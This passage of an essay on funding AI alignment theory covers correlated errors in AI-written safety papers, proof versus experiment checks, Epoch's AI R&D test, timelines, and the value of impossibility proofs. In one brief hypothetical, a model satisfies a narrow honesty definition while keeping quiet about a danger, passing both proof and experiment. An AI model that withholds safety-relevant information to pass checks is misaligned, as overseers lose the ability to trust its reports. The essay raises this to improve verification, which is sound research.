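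In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why more research might even make people overconfident. Suppose AI agents write ten papers arguing that the next model is safe, and each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is about one in ten million. But if the papers all rest on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance is one in five. The rating agencies made the same kind of mistake about mortgage securities when they treated shared errors as independent. Papers by AI agents are especially likely to share errors, because the agents may have the same weights and training data.

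Resolution thinks theory can help with this problem. Researchers can check an AI's idea by trying to prove it and by running an experiment, and the two checks catch different mistakes. Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", which may be true when the definitions are right. But if a definition of honesty leaves out misleading silence, a model could pass both the proof and the experiment while keeping quiet about a danger. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

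AI agents are still weak at some of the experimental work too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Chen and colleagues' agents did much better against people, but those people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the method in Epoch's test was a finished piece of research. Epoch's October result may not hold for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities AI needs for this kind of research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

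So defining concepts and choosing tests do seem to be becoming bottlenecks, while running a well-specified test is becoming easier. Funders should be less willing to pay people to prove theorems already stated, and more willing to pay theorists who work with experimenters to find out whether a definition fits real models. The best place to start is probably a theory of generalisation, which would explain how training in one situation affects behaviour in another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people cannot directly check an AI's work on the hardest alignment questions. People may instead have to train it on easier questions and predict whether its good performance will carry over. The hypothetical theory of fading corrections is a small part of this work.

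### Is there time for any theory?

*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026), a podcast episode, reports that Resolution's chief scientist thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. MIRI says alignment is not on track to be solved in time. In *Project Hindsight*, basic research aimed at a particular problem typically took nine years to be used in a weapon. If alignment theory takes as long, most of the work funders start now will be too late.

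RESI replies that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people concentrate on the right questions, and that AI tools will speed them up. It adds that definitions and impossibility proofs can improve current systems along the way, so progress does not depend on a single breakthrough. Its founders also want to start now because safety mechanisms will be harder to add once people rely on AI systems everywhere.

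The history of cryptography supports RESI's view of how fast theorists can work, but gives much less support to its view of how fast anyone uses the results. Web servers were still open to Bleichenbacher's attack in 1998, four years after theorists had published a safer format. AI may greatly speed up the mathematics without making companies adopt the results any faster. RESI hopes that AI companies will want its designs because they reduce the risks of releasing a model, and that visiting researchers will bring ideas to them.

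Impossibility proofs can be useful sooner, because people can act on a warning without building anything new. Doyle's single example in 1978 gave engineers a reason to check the margins of controllers they were already designing. Resolution intends to say so publicly if its researchers find only obstacles to alignment, and it gives this as one reason for staying independent of the AI companies. Governments deciding whether to slow AI development could use such a result even if nobody had found a way around the obstacle.
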